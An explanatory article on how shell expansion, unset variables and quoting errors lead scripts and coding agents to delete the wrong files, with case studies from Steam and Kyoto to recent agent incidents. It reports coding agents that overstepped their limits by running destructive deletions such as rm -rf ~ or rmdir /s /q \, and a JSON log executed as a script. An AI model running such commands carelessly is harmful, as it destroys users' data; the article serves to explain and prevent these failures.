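# How coding agents misread shell state and delete the wrong files

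## How a shell command depends on state it does not show

`rm -rf "$HOME"` is a command for a Unix shell, the program that reads typed instructions on Linux and macOS and starts other programs to carry them out. This command starts `rm`, which deletes files without moving them to a recycle bin. The `r` option makes `rm` delete directories and everything inside them. The `f` option makes it delete without asking for confirmation and show no error if the named file does not exist. `rm` prints nothing when the deletion succeeds.

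A reader cannot tell from a command that deletes `$HOME` which directory it will remove. `$HOME` stands for the value of a variable, and after an ordinary login that value is the path of the user's home directory, which holds their documents, keys and settings. If an earlier line set HOME to `/tmp/build-7`, the same command deletes a disposable scratch directory instead.

People have made mistakes with such commands for decades, and coding agents, programs in which a language model writes code and runs shell commands, now make them too. In 2025 and 2026, these mistakes led agents to delete home directories and whole drives. In the most visible case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reused the HOME variable for a temporary directory and then deleted the real home directory.

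*Ambient state* is everything outside a command's text that affects what the command does: variables, the working directory, shell options, links and existing files. These take effect at different points between when the command is typed and when files are deleted.

### From a typed line to a finished path

Bash, the most common shell on Linux, first splits a line into tokens. It then performs *expansion*, replacing variables, tildes and wildcards with their values. GNU's *3.5 Shell Expansions*, a chapter of the Bash manual, gives the order:

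1. Brace expansion turns `{a,b}.txt` into `a.txt b.txt`.
2. Working from left to right, Bash replaces `~` with the home directory, `$HOME` with its value, `$((2+3))` with the result of the sum and `$(date)` with the output of the command inside.
3. Word splitting cuts the unquoted results of step 2 into separate arguments, normally at spaces, tabs and line breaks.
4. Filename expansion replaces a pattern such as `*.log` with the names of the files that match it.
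5. Quote removal deletes the quotation marks. By then, as GNU's *10.4.1 The Stages of Word Expansion* explains, they have done their job, which was to hold off the earlier steps where the writer wanted that.

Only brace expansion, word splitting and filename expansion can turn one word into several, apart from a few special forms for lists. A command that uses `~` instead of `$HOME` still depends on that variable, because Bash expands `~` to the value of HOME whenever HOME is set.

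Suppose a user called ana is working in `/home/ana/site`, HOME holds `/home/ana`, and the shell reads this:

```
rm -rf "$HOME"/cache/*.tmp logs
```

Bash replaces `$HOME` with `/home/ana`. The quotes protect that value from splitting, but the star is outside them, so it still works as a wildcard. If the cache directory contains `a.tmp` and `b.tmp`, the pattern becomes two paths. Bash then removes the quotes. According to Oregon State University's documentation, it treats the first word as the program's name and the rest as its arguments. So `rm` receives `-rf`, `/home/ana/cache/a.tmp`, `/home/ana/cache/b.tmp` and `logs`.

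`rm` receives only that list. The Bash Hackers Wiki's *Expansions and substitutions* illustrates this with `echo`, which receives the words "Hello world" and not the variable that held them. `rm` cannot distinguish a typed path from one supplied by a variable, so it cannot warn that HOME has an unexpected value. GNU's version of `rm` refuses to delete `/`, the root of the whole file system, unless the user overrides the refusal, but it treats a home directory like any other path.

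Some of the ambient state takes effect only after the shell has processed the command. The argument `logs` is a relative path, which the operating system looks up from the working directory. The command deletes the site's logs if it runs in `/home/ana/site`, but it deletes `/home/ana/logs` if it runs one level higher. Symbolic links, which are small files that point to other paths, also matter at this stage. If `current` links to `/srv/releases/41`, then `rm -rf current` removes only the link, but `rm -rf current/cache` deletes the directory `/srv/releases/41/cache`.

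How a command expands depends on the shell and its options. When no file matches a pattern, Bash passes the pattern on unchanged by default, but drops it if the option `nullglob` is set. zsh, the default shell on macOS, instead stops with an error and does not start the program. By default, zsh also does not split unquoted variables into words. A line that is safe in one of these shells may therefore be unsafe in the other.

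### Parents, children and subshells

HOME is an *environment variable*, a named value that a process (a running program) copies to the processes it starts, called its children. The login program sets HOME, the terminal passes it to the shell, and the shell passes it to `rm` and every other program it starts. A child can change its own copy and pass the new value to its own children, but the parent's value stays the same. This is why Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, tells users to `export` a variable in the terminal before launching the agent.

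A plain assignment such as `DIR=/tmp/x` creates a variable that the shell can expand but does not pass to the programs it starts. `export` adds the variable to the environment, which those programs inherit. `HOME` is already in the environment, so `HOME=/tmp/x` changes both the value the shell substitutes for `$HOME` and the value every later program inherits.

An assignment on the same line as a command behaves differently, and here the order of expansion catches people out:

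```
HOME=/tmp/x echo "$HOME"
HOME=/tmp/x bash -c 'echo "$HOME"'
```

The first line prints the old home directory because the shell expands `"$HOME"` before it starts `echo`. The new value goes only into the environment of `echo`, which doesn't use it. The second line prints `/tmp/x` because the single quotes stop the outer shell from expanding the variable. The inner shell, which has inherited the new value, expands it instead.

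A *subshell* is a copy of the shell in a separate process. Bash makes one for commands in parentheses, for `$(...)`, and normally for each part of a pipeline. The copy starts with all of the shell's variables, including those it does not export, and with its working directory and options. Any changes the subshell makes to these are lost when it ends. After `(cd build; make)`, the shell is still in the directory where it began. Without the parentheses, it would be in `build`, and a relative path on the next line would refer to a different place.

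### How a coding agent uses a shell

A language model produces text. OpenAI explains in its description of its shell tool that a model on its own can propose a command but not execute it. The *harness* is the program that runs the model's commands and returns their output to the model. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness and Codex is OpenAI's.

According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), Codex builds a prompt from its instructions and the user's request and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls`. Codex runs the command, appends the output to the prompt as text, and queries the model again, repeating this until the model stops requesting tools. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. A slide in UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals* shows a smaller example, where a single request to Codex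 started six processes, each a new `/bin/zsh -lc` running one command.

The model therefore has only a written record of the shell's state. In Bolin's example, the message about the local environment contains the path of the working directory and the name of the shell. A separate message describes the sandbox and any folders the agent may write to. If the working directory changes during the conversation, Codex adds a message with the new path. To find out the value of HOME, the model has to print it or work it out from earlier commands. Those commands may no longer be there word for word, because Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a certain length.

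`rm` makes this worse because it normally prints nothing when it succeeds. After a successful `rm -rf`, the harness returns the same result to the model whether the directory was a scratch copy or somebody's home directory.

### What survives between calls

A harness can run every command in the same shell or start a new shell for each command. This choice determines whether a variable set in one call still exists in the next.

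Anthropic's *Bash tool* documents the first design, for developers who write their own harness. The application keeps one Bash process alive, so the working directory and variables carry over between commands until the shell restarts. Anthropic's sample code restarts the shell whenever a command exceeds its time limit, but the message returned to the model gives only the timeout and its length in seconds. It doesn't mention that the restart has undone any directory change and cleared any exported variables.

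Claude Code mixes the two designs. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, it runs each command in a separate process and then restores part of the state. A `cd` carries over to later commands if it stays inside the project or a directory the user has added. Otherwise, Claude Code returns to the project directory and appends a line beginning "Shell cwd was reset to" to the result. A `cd` never carries over in subagents, which are helper sessions started by the main agent. It is also lost, with a notice in the result, when Claude Code moves the command to the background, which happens to most commands that reach their time limit (two minutes by default).

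In Claude Code, a variable set in one command, even with `export`, is not available in the next unless the user has set up a file or startup hook to supply it each time. Claude Code reads aliases, functions and shell options from the user's startup file once, at the start of the session, and applies them to every command. The rule for variables used to be the opposite. *BashTool*, by gerred, reproduces a tool prompt from early 2025 that told the model that all commands share one session and that variables persist. Anyone who learned the tool from that prompt would expect an `export` to last.

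In Bolin's account, Codex's shell tool starts a new process for each call and can take a `workdir` along with the command. *Working Directory Commands in Codex CLI v0.149.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the user can also move the whole session with `/cd`, but commands still inherit the original session's environment. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a policy that controls which environment variables Codex passes to the processes it launches. A user can start with no variables or a small core set, then exclude or include variables by name, or set their values. OpenOxide's *Command Execution*, a third-party reading of the source code, adds that Codex clears all inherited variables before running a command and then rebuilds the environment.

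Two further settings in OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* can affect which variables a command uses. By default, Codex allows login shells, which read the user's startup files and may set variables again. It also runs commands through a pseudo-terminal on most systems, and a shell left open inside one would keep its own variables until it exited.

| Harness | Working directory | Variables a command has set | Shell options |
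|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Bash tool for developers | Persists until a restart | Persist until a restart | Persist until a restart |
| Claude Code | Persists inside the project and added directories | Do not persist | Come from the startup file, for every command |
| Codex, new process for each call | Comes from the call or the session | Do not persist | Start afresh with each shell |

An agent might run `export HOME=/tmp/build-7` in one call and `rm -rf "$HOME"` in the next. In a persistent session, the second command deletes the scratch directory. In Claude Code, or in Codex with a new process for each call, the second shell ordinarily starts with the user's real HOME, so the command targets the user's home directory. The same happens in a persistent session if a timeout restarts it between the two calls. If the agent had used a new variable name, such as BUILD_DIR, the second shell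 would normally have had no value for it.

### Permission modes

Whether the harness allows such a command depends on two separate controls. A sandbox is an operating-system restriction on which files and networks a command can reach. An approval policy determines when the harness asks for approval before running a command.

OpenAI's *Codex* documentation lists three sandbox settings. `read-only` permits no changes, `workspace-write` permits changes in the current project and in temporary directories, and `danger-full-access` removes the restriction. Codex also has three common approval policies. Under `untrusted`, it asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under `on-request`, it asks when it needs to leave the sandbox, and under `never`, it does not ask. The `--yolo` flag turns on *full-access mode*, which has no sandbox and no approvals, and OpenAI marks it as not recommended.

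Anthropic describes a Manual mode for Claude Code that asks before most edits and shell commands. The person approving a command sees only its text, and still has to know what HOME holds in the shell that will run it. The `acceptEdits` mode approves file edits and some common commands, including `rm`, inside the working directory. Plan mode lets the model explore and propose changes but not edit the source. In auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, a second model reviews most actions in the user's place. The `bypassPermissions` mode skips nearly all prompts, but still asks about certain dangerous `rm` commands unless the user has turned that prompt off. Claude Code's sandbox is a separate setting, so `bypassPermissions` amounts to full-access mode only when no sandbox is on and the user has turned off the remaining prompts.

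## Empty and unset variables

Suppose an agent sets `BUILD_DIR` in one call and runs `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR/"*` in the next, which starts a new shell where `BUILD_DIR` is unset. Bash replaces the variable with an empty string, leaving the pattern `/*`, which expands to everything in the root directory, including `/bin`, `/etc` and `/home`. `rm` then deletes whatever the user has permission to delete.

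In this class of error, a command builds a path from an empty or unset variable, and what remains of the path refers to a much larger part of the file system. GNU `rm`'s built-in protection for `/` does not help, because `rm` receives `/bin` and `/etc` as separate arguments and never `/` itself. O'Reilly's *Deleting Files Using an Empty Variable* includes the admission "Yes, we've done this" and treats the error as a standard hazard of shell scripting.

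How much damage an empty variable does depends on how the command uses it:

| Command | Effect when DIR holds nothing |
|---|---|
| `rm -rf "$DIR"` | Deletes nothing, because no file has an empty name |
| `rm -rf "$DIR/"*` | Deletes the contents of the root directory |
| `cd $DIR; rm -rf *` | `cd` without an argument goes to the home directory, where `rm` deletes everything except hidden files |
| `find $DIR -type f -delete` | GNU's `find` starts from the working directory and deletes every file below it |

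### Unset or empty

A variable is *unset* if the shell has no variable of that name. It is *empty* if it exists but its value has no characters, as after `DIR=`. In both cases `"$DIR"` expands to an empty string, so the commands in the table do the same damage. A script can tell the two apart with `${DIR+yes}`, which expands to `yes` if `DIR` exists, even when it is empty.

The distinction between empty and unset variables matters because some safeguards, such as the shell option `set -u`, stop a script at an unset variable but not at an empty one. The expansion `${DIR:?}` stops the command in both cases.

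The meaning of `~` in Bash depends on whether HOME is unset or empty. If HOME is unset, Bash looks up the user's home directory in the system's account records, so `~/cache` still leads to the right place. If HOME is empty, `~/cache` becomes `/cache`. A Claude Code settings file can set a variable but cannot remove one, so Anthropic suggests overriding an unwanted variable with an empty string. This does no harm in Anthropic's example, a switch that selects a cloud provider, but emptying a variable that holds a path can direct a command to the wrong files.

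### A failed command that leaves a variable empty

Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* reproduces bug report 3671 from Valve's tracker for the Linux version of Steam, its game store and launcher. In January 2015, a GitHub user called keyvin moved his Steam folder to another drive and made a symbolic link to the new location. Steam did not start, could not find the folder when he pointed to it, and then crashed. When he launched it again, it reinstalled itself. He then discovered that it had deleted everything his account owned, starting from the root directory and including his backups on a 3-terabyte external drive attached under `/media`.

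Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, trace the error to two lines of Steam's start script, `steam.sh`:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
# 342 lines later
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is meant to find the folder that contains the script:

1. `$0` holds the name under which the script was started. `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, so `/opt/steam/steam.sh` becomes `/opt/steam`.
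2. A subshell changes to that directory and prints its full path, which Bash stores in STEAMROOT.
3. If a user goes to the folder and types `bash steam.sh`, `$0` contains no slash. Bash has nothing to remove, and the result is still `steam.sh`.
4. `cd steam.sh` fails, because `steam.sh` is a file and not a directory. The `&&` allows `echo` to run only after a successful `cd`, so the subshell prints nothing.
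5. Bash stores an empty string in STEAMROOT and continues with the script.

When the script reaches the `rm` line, `"$STEAMROOT/"*` has become `/*`. (Virtual Curiosities explains step 3 differently, with `${0%/*}` itself coming out empty. That is wrong, although the outcome is the same.)

For an empty STEAMROOT to cause a deletion, Steam also had to run `reset_steam()`, the function that contains the `rm` line. It runs only when Steam tries to repair a failed start by reinstalling itself. According to Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024), a second, unset variable seems to have triggered that function. Another user hit the bug when he started `steam.sh` directly with debugging turned on, and Neowin's *Moving the Steam folder on Linux is causing users entire file systems* reports that he lost his home directory. Starting the script by hand could well produce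 a `$0` without a slash, but keyvin launched Steam in the ordinary way, and why his STEAMROOT was empty remains unexplained.

GamingOnLinux's *Steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) points out that the line above the `rm` command is a comment reading "# Scary!", so somebody at Valve had seen the danger. TweakTown reports that Valve confirmed the bug had affected a "handful of users".

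STEAMROOT was set but empty, so `set -u` would not have caught it. Strict mode's check for failed commands, `set -e`, could have stopped the script at the assignment. The linter ShellCheck now warns about this pattern in *SC2115*, which uses Steam's line as its example.

Giving an empty variable a default value does not always help. Lazarek and colleagues also examined a 2005 bug in `debootstrap`, a script that installs a basic Debian system into a directory the user names. If the user left out the directory, the script used the working directory. When the user had only asked for a list of packages, the script printed the list and then deleted that directory, 276 lines after the line that had set it as the target. The person who reported the bug had run the script in their home directory.

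### A script that changes while it runs

Kyoto University lost far more data in December 2021 because a variable was unset. According to the university's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021), a backup program on its supercomputer deleted about 34 million files, or 77 terabytes, between 17:32 on 14 December and 12:43 on 16 December. The files belonged to 14 research groups, and the university could not restore four groups' files from backup. About 28 terabytes were unrecoverable, according to RCR Wireless' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research*.

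Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the system, took full responsibility in a letter published by the university. The Stack's *HPE software update wipes 77TB from Japanese supercomputer* quotes the letter in translation. The backup script used `find` to delete log files older than ten days. HPE had renamed the variable passed to `find` to make the script easier to read, then overwrote the script while it was still running. Bash continued with the new version, in which the variable was undefined, and `find` deleted files in the main storage area, `/LARGE0`, instead of old logs.

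This could happen because Bash reads and runs a script one complete command at a time. An earlier command can change how Bash interprets a later one, for example by defining an alias or turning on extra pattern syntax, so Bash cannot safely parse the whole file in advance. Reading this way also lets Bash take commands from a keyboard or another program, where later lines may not exist yet.

Before Bash starts another program, it records its place in the script as a byte offset. When that program finishes, Bash resumes reading the file from that offset. If somebody has overwritten the file in the meantime, Bash reads the new text from that offset.

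A simplified script, which is not HPE's, shows the consequence. It runs a long backup and then deletes old logs:

```
logdir=logs
run_backup
find "/data/$logdir" -type f -mtime +10 -delete
```

While `run_backup` is working, an administrator overwrites the file with a version that uses a clearer name:

```
log_directory=logs
run_backup
find "/data/$log_directory" -type f -mtime +10 -delete
```

The first two lines of the old script take up 23 bytes. In the new script, the text after byte 23 begins in the middle of `run_backup`, because the longer variable name shifts the text by seven bytes. Bash therefore reads `backup`, reports that it cannot find the command, and moves on to the next line. Because Bash has set `logdir` but not `log_directory`, `find` searches `/data/` and deletes every file there that is old enough. Either version of the script would have worked if it had run from beginning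 to end.

Kyoto University's dates fit this account. `find` counts age in whole days, so `-mtime +10` matches files that are at least 11 days old. The university lost files that had not changed since 17:32 on 3 December, exactly 11 days before the deletion started. The age limit apparently worked as intended, and only the path was wrong.

An administrator can avoid the problem by writing the new version to a separate file and renaming it over the old one, because the running shell still has the old file open and finishes with that. Kyoto University suspended its backups after the loss and resumed them on 31 January 2022, after taking measures to prevent a repeat, according to its *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems*.

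### An agent that uses a variable in the wrong shell

On 19 July 2026 Claude Code deleted part of the archive of the Mythic Society in Bengaluru, which has been documenting old stone inscriptions, temples and coins. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog post that draws on GitHub issue 82165, prints the command. The agent, running Anthropic's Fable 5 model, was supposed to clear an application's cache. It used `find` to look for directories with "ache" in their names and to run the following for each one:

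```
sudo -u www-data sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null" _ {} \;
```

The outer shell starts `find`, which starts an inner shell, `sh`, for each directory. `find` replaces `{}` with the directory's path, and the inner shell receives that path as `$1`. The inner shell should have expanded `$1`, but double quotes allow expansion, so the outer shell replaced it before `find` started. The outer shell had no arguments, so its `$1` was unset, and each inner shell received `rm -rf ""/*`, which is equivalent to `rm -rf /*`. Single quotes around the inner command would have prevented this.

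The command also sent error messages to `/dev/null`, which discards them. This would have hidden any "Permission denied" messages from system directories, an early sign that `rm` had reached files outside the cache.

The agent was working in WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows and makes the Windows drives available under `/mnt`. The deletion spread to the C: and D: drives, and the society lost roughly 15% of its records. The CyberSec Guru attributes the spread to elevated privileges, but the command in its post runs `rm` as `www-data`, an ordinary account for web servers. That account didn't need special privileges to delete the Windows files, because WSL by default lets every Linux account write to whatever the Windows user can. According to the same post, the agent noticed that files were disappearing and tried to stop the process, but Claude Code's safety classifier blocked the agent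 twice. The deletion lasted about four minutes, until the user shut down WSL.

Anthropic had tried to deal with this kind of command less than two weeks earlier. Collab365's *Claude Code blocks agents from wrecking session files and running blind deletes* reports that versions 2.1.203 to 2.1.205, released around 7–8 July, made auto mode ask before running `rm -rf` with unresolved variables. The society was using version 2.1.204, but it is unclear whether that version already had the check. If it did, the check may have missed a variable inside a quoted string meant for another shell.

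### Deletions with an uncertain cause

An earlier Claude Code incident looks similar but is harder to classify. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a 2025 report by a user named Wolak, who lost every file he owned on an Ubuntu system in WSL2. The logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`. Running `rm -rf /*` would produce such messages, but an empty variable or a stray space before a slash could each lead to that command, so the messages alone do not establish the cause.

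The same is true of a deletion in March 2024 that involved KDE Plasma, a desktop environment for Linux. After a user installed a theme called "Gray Layout", his system began to behave oddly, asked for the administrator's password and wiped his files, according to Hackaday's *User Beware the Fine Line Between Content and Code* (2024). KDE responded by warning that third-party themes "can and will run arbitrary code", as GamingOnLinux's *3rd party KDE Plasma Global Themes and Widgets can lead to data* (2024) reported.

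In a forum thread, *A KDE theme just wiped out a user's data*, users who inspected the theme found components written for Plasma 5, the previous version of the desktop. They pointed to one called plasmaConfSaver. If it relied on a path that Plasma 6 no longer supplied, it could have run `rm` with an empty variable. This is plausible, but too little is known about the command and its values to count the theme with the Steam and Kyoto incidents.

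## Quoting, word splitting and escaping

Even when a variable holds the right value, a command can delete the wrong files because the shell may interpret the text differently from how the command's author meant it. In *unwanted splitting*, the shell reads one path as two because it contains a space. In *unwanted expansion*, the shell replaces a character that the author meant literally, such as a `~` in a directory's name. *Escaping* means marking a character as literal, and escaping errors arise when one interpreter passes text to another that has different escaping rules.

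In Bash, quotation marks control both splitting and expansion:

| How the path is written | Splits at spaces | Expands `~` and `*` | Expands `$HOME` and `$(date)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without quotes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In double quotes | No | No | Yes |
| In single quotes | No | No | No |

A backslash outside quotes protects only the character that follows it.

### Paths that split at spaces

In 2011, Bumblebee, a program that supported Nvidia's Optimus graphics on Linux laptops, had this command on line 351 of its install script:

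```
rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg
```

A developer meant to delete one directory, `/usr/lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`, but typed a space after `/usr`, so Bash passed `rm` two paths. The first, `/usr`, holds most of the programs on a Linux system. The second, `/lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg`, probably didn't exist, as Virtual Curiosities points out, but the `f` option would have kept `rm` from reporting the missing path. The user who filed the bug had to reinstall Linux.

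Bash split this line at the typed space in its first step, before any expansion, and no variable was involved. Quotation marks would still have kept `rm -rf` from deleting anything, because `"/usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg"` is a single path that does not exist. According to *bash coding style*, a collection of scripting conventions and cautionary examples, the developer explained that he "was very tired that night". One reader said in *Colony Collapse Disorder strikes the spacebar* (2011), a discussion thread from the time, that he had read the change ten times before he noticed the space.

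Apple's error in iTunes 2.0 was harder to find by reading the script, because the space was in the name of the user's disk. Benson (2001), in *Has a Debian developer ever unintentionally wiped out user files like Apple?*, replied to a message that quoted the installer's script for Mac OS X. It used this command to delete the old version of iTunes:

```
rm -rf $2Applications/iTunes.app 2> /dev/null
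```

`$2` is the second argument that the installer passed to this script, and it gives the location of the disk on which the user was installing iTunes. The script runs the command only if a copy of iTunes already exists at the same path. The command needs the `r` option because, as Benson explains, a Mac application is a directory that the desktop displays as a single file.

Mac OS X makes additional disks available under `/Volumes`. If a user installs iTunes on a disk called "Disk 1", Bash splits the unquoted path `/Volumes/Disk 1/Applications/iTunes.app` into two arguments, `/Volumes/Disk` and `1/Applications/iTunes.app`. If the Mac has another disk called "Disk", `rm` erases it. This example comes from a comment on the post *iTunes 2.0 Installer Deletes Hard Drives* (Cheviot, 2001), whose author had lost more than 100 gigabytes.

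A space at the start of a disk's name is worse. For a disk called " Music", the first argument is `/Volumes/`, which contains all the additional disks. Mac users did name disks this way, and the journalist Adam Engst, quoted in 512 Pixels' *The Terrible Tale of iTunes 2*, singled out leading spaces as the danger.

*so it goes* (2004), a programmer's blog post, describes the same accident with a folder. The programmer had put a space before "Test Project" to make the folder appear at the top of his home directory. A script used by Apple's programming tools was supposed to delete the folders inside `/Users/rainer/ Test Project/subfolder/`, but it read this as three paths: `/Users/rainer/`, `Test` and `Project/subfolder`. He had used spaces in the names of his current folders for a year without trouble. A space at the start of a name is more dangerous than one in the middle because the text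 before it is the complete path of the parent directory. The text before a middle space usually ends partway through a name and matches nothing.

One detail of the iTunes case remains unexplained. The path in the test before the deletion is also unquoted, so a space in it gives the test an extra argument. As another commenter on Cheviot's post objected, such a test fails with an error in Bash, and the script skips the deletion. Since users did lose their files, either the shell on those Macs accepted the malformed test or another part of the installer deleted the files.

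Apple released the installer on a Friday night in November 2001 and withdrew it the next morning. Before the weekend ended, it released a corrected version that put quotation marks around the path in both the test and the `rm` command. Apple said the problem affected "a limited number of systems". When MacTech's *Apple posts iTunes 2.0.1 for Mac OS X, corrects major bug* (2001) announced the new version, Apple had not said whether users could recover their files. Engst later mentioned reports that Apple was quietly offering to pay for recovery.

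Spinellis (2001), in *Risks of the space character in Unix filenames*, used the iTunes bug to show how common the pattern was. Unix users traditionally chose short names such as `src` and `bin`, so script writers rarely had to handle spaces. Windows and the Mac then introduced names with spaces, such as "Documents and Settings". Spinellis found unquoted variables in the article that first described the Bourne shell, Bash's ancestor, and in a standard Unix textbook. He also searched for `$*`, which loses the boundaries between a script's arguments when passing them on, and found 43 uses in NetBSD's source code and 49 in Mandrake Linux's scripts.

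His own example, `diff -b old/$i $i`, compares two copies of a file and shows why such errors can go unnoticed for years. If `$i` holds `ch2.figure 3.dot`, `diff` receives four names instead of two, reports an extra operand and stops. `rm` accepts any number of names, so the same mistake in an `rm` command deletes whatever files the pieces match.

Spinellis recommended double quotes around every variable that should stay one word, and the linter ShellCheck now warns when they are missing. He rejected turning off splitting at spaces entirely, because most scripts rely on it. Quotes don't help when a command such as `find` returns a list of names, because they turn the whole list into one argument.

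### A directory named ~

A directory can be *named* `~`, the character that Bash expands to the home directory when it starts an unquoted word. Such directories usually come from an earlier quoting error. *rm rf home*, another programmer's blog post, prints a backup script that contained these two lines:

```
BACKUP_PATH="~/backups"
mkdir -p $BACKUP_PATH
```

The quotation marks in the first line stopped Bash from expanding the `~`. In the second line, Bash replaced `$BACKUP_PATH` with `~/backups` but didn't expand the tilde, because it doesn't expand tildes that come from a variable's value. `mkdir` therefore created a directory called `~` inside the working directory, with `backups` inside it.

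The programmer saw the odd name in a listing, typed `rm -rf ~` and deleted their home directory, including the keys for logging in to the server. The server didn't accept passwords, so they had to create new keys through the connection that was still open.

Hansen, in *Becoming Homeless*, made the same mistake with `rm -r ~`. He noticed when `rm`, run without the `f` option, prompted him to confirm the deletion of a write-protected file, `.ssh/config`. By then his home directory was empty, and he had to rely on a weekly backup. He should have used `rm -r ./~`, where the tilde is not at the start of the word, or quoted the tilde, as in `rm -r '~'`.

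Claude Code made this error in November 2025. Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, summarises GitHub issue 12637, dated 28 November. Claude Code had created a directory named `~` by mistake and later tried to clean it up with this command:

```
rm -rf ~
```

The shell replaced the `~` with the path of the user's home directory, so `rm` never received the name of the directory that Claude Code was trying to remove. It is less clear how that directory came to exist. Claude Code may have quoted a path, as in the backup script, or passed a path beginning with `~/` to a program other than a shell. Most programs do not expand tildes and would create a directory named `~`.

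Other commands that contain a tilde are easy to confuse with this one. fegome90-cmd reported in *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session* that the coding agent Cursor ran `rm -rf ~ && ls -la` on 13 August 2025 while fixing a web demo. macOS blocked some of the deletions, but the user lost personal documents. The report mentions no directory named `~`, so it does not show whether Cursor meant the character literally. In December 2025, Claude Code wiped a Mac by including a stray `~/` argument in a command. That was a different kind of error, because the shell read the command exactly as written.

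### Backslashes between PowerShell and cmd

Windows has two common shells, the older `cmd` and the newer PowerShell, which escape characters differently. In February 2026, a developer asked GPT-5.3 Codex, running in full-access mode, to remove Python's cache folders. The resulting PowerShell script emptied his F: drive. Gizmochina reports that he lost project files and Docker data and recovered only part of them from backups.

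The script used `cmd` to run `rmdir`, the Windows command for deleting directories. The `/s` option deletes everything inside a directory, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. PowerShell's own `rmdir` doesn't accept these options, which is a reason to call `cmd` from a PowerShell script.

Press accounts describe the faulty line without printing it. ITdaily's *ChatGPT Codex erases hard drive after minor typo* identifies the fault as the character pair `\"`, and a line of this form fits the descriptions:

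```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"$dir\""
```

Suppose `$dir` holds `F:\app\__pycache__`. The author of the line wants `cmd` to receive that path inside quotation marks, but PowerShell reads the line as follows:

1. The backslash is an ordinary character in PowerShell, which uses the backtick for escaping. The quotation mark after the first backslash therefore ends the string, and the string contains `rmdir /s /q \`.
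2. PowerShell treats the rest, `$dir\""`, as a separate argument and replaces the variable with its value.
3. `cmd` receives both arguments, removes the outer quotation marks and runs `rmdir /s /q \ F:\app\__pycache__\`.
4. `rmdir` accepts several paths, and the first one here is a lone backslash, which in Windows means the root of the current drive.

The current drive was F:, so the command was equivalent to `rmdir /s /q F:\`, the form that TechRounder's *When Your AI Deletes Your Drive* gives. The script ran it again for each cache folder, although one run was enough to target the entire drive.

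In Bash and many programming languages, `\"` is the correct way to write a quotation mark inside a double-quoted string, so the line looks right to anyone who reads it by Bash's rules, including a person whom the agent asks for approval. Herter (2026), in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, understates the problem by calling it a simple typo. Herter's remedy, a script that deletes the folder with PowerShell's own commands, is more useful because it doesn't need a second layer of quoting.

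A post on OpenAI's forum, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, does print the command. A Codex agent wanted to delete a small test folder called `qa,comma` and ran this:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""
```

The command timed out after about 14 seconds, and almost everything in the user's workspace was gone. The user suspected that the folder's name had been lost and that `rmdir` had defaulted to the working directory. Under PowerShell's rules, though, `rmdir` more likely received the lone backslash, which refers to the root of the E: drive. A sandbox that kept `rmdir` from deleting anything else would explain why the user reported losses only in the workspace, but the post doesn't mention one. Someone replied, promising to escalate the case and saying that other users had reported similar problems.

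One of those may be in another thread, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*. A user there asked Codex to move a project and lost other files in the surrounding folder, `X:\Nekolyst Projects`. The command in the post has nested quotation marks with no escaping:

```
cmd /c "rd /s /q "X:\Nekolyst Projects\VS Code Extensions\dialogue-metadata-editor""
```

`rd` is a short name for `rmdir`. PowerShell would end the string at the second quotation mark and split the path at its spaces, as in the iTunes case. But the pieces would be `X:\Nekolyst`, `Projects\VS`, `Code` and `Extensions\dialogue-metadata-editor`, and none of these is the folder that lost files. Forum software often removes a backslash before a quotation mark when a user pastes a command as ordinary text. If that happened here, Codex's command contained the same `\"` as in the other two cases, and `rd` received the root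 of the X: drive.

The lone backslash has also appeared with another company's agent. On 21 July 2026, Google's Antigravity erased much of a user's C: drive after he asked it to delete the working folders from a session. In the user's report, *CRITICAL BUG*, the agent gives the command as `rmdir /s /q \` and blames a syntax error. An agent's account of its mistake is weak evidence for the cause, but PowerShell would reduce a path wrapped in `\"` to a lone backslash. A Cursor user who had asked for a copy of a Git repository also lost most of a C: drive. *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C* lists a `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q` command among those the agent ran but omits the path, so the cause could be something else.

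### A log file that Bash ran as a script

On 4 August 2026, a Windows user asked Codex to examine the records of earlier sessions, and Codex deleted the user's home directory. *Data as Code*, a blog post about GitHub issue 36937, reconstructs how this happened. Codex stores each session in a file with one JSON record per line. It wrote a command for Git Bash, a version of Bash for Windows, and put the path of a session file where Bash expects a script. The post doesn't give the exact command, but `bash session.jsonl` would run the file as a script, whereas `cat session.jsonl` would only display it.

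The first record in the file contained OpenAI's instructions to the model, including examples of commands it must never run. The instructions put these examples between backticks, the usual way to mark code in documentation. In Bash, backticks are an older way of writing `$(...)`, so Bash runs whatever is between them. A simplified record, which doesn't use OpenAI's wording, shows the effect:

```
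{"type":"instructions","text":"Never run `rm -rf $HOME`."}
```

A file that makes no sense as a script can still do damage if Bash runs it. JSON puts text in double quotes, and Bash runs commands between backticks inside double quotes. It also finishes all the expansions on a line before it looks for a program to start. If the text contains `rm -rf $HOME` between backticks, Bash runs that command first to substitute its output. It then tries to start a program called `type:instructions` and fails because there isn't one.

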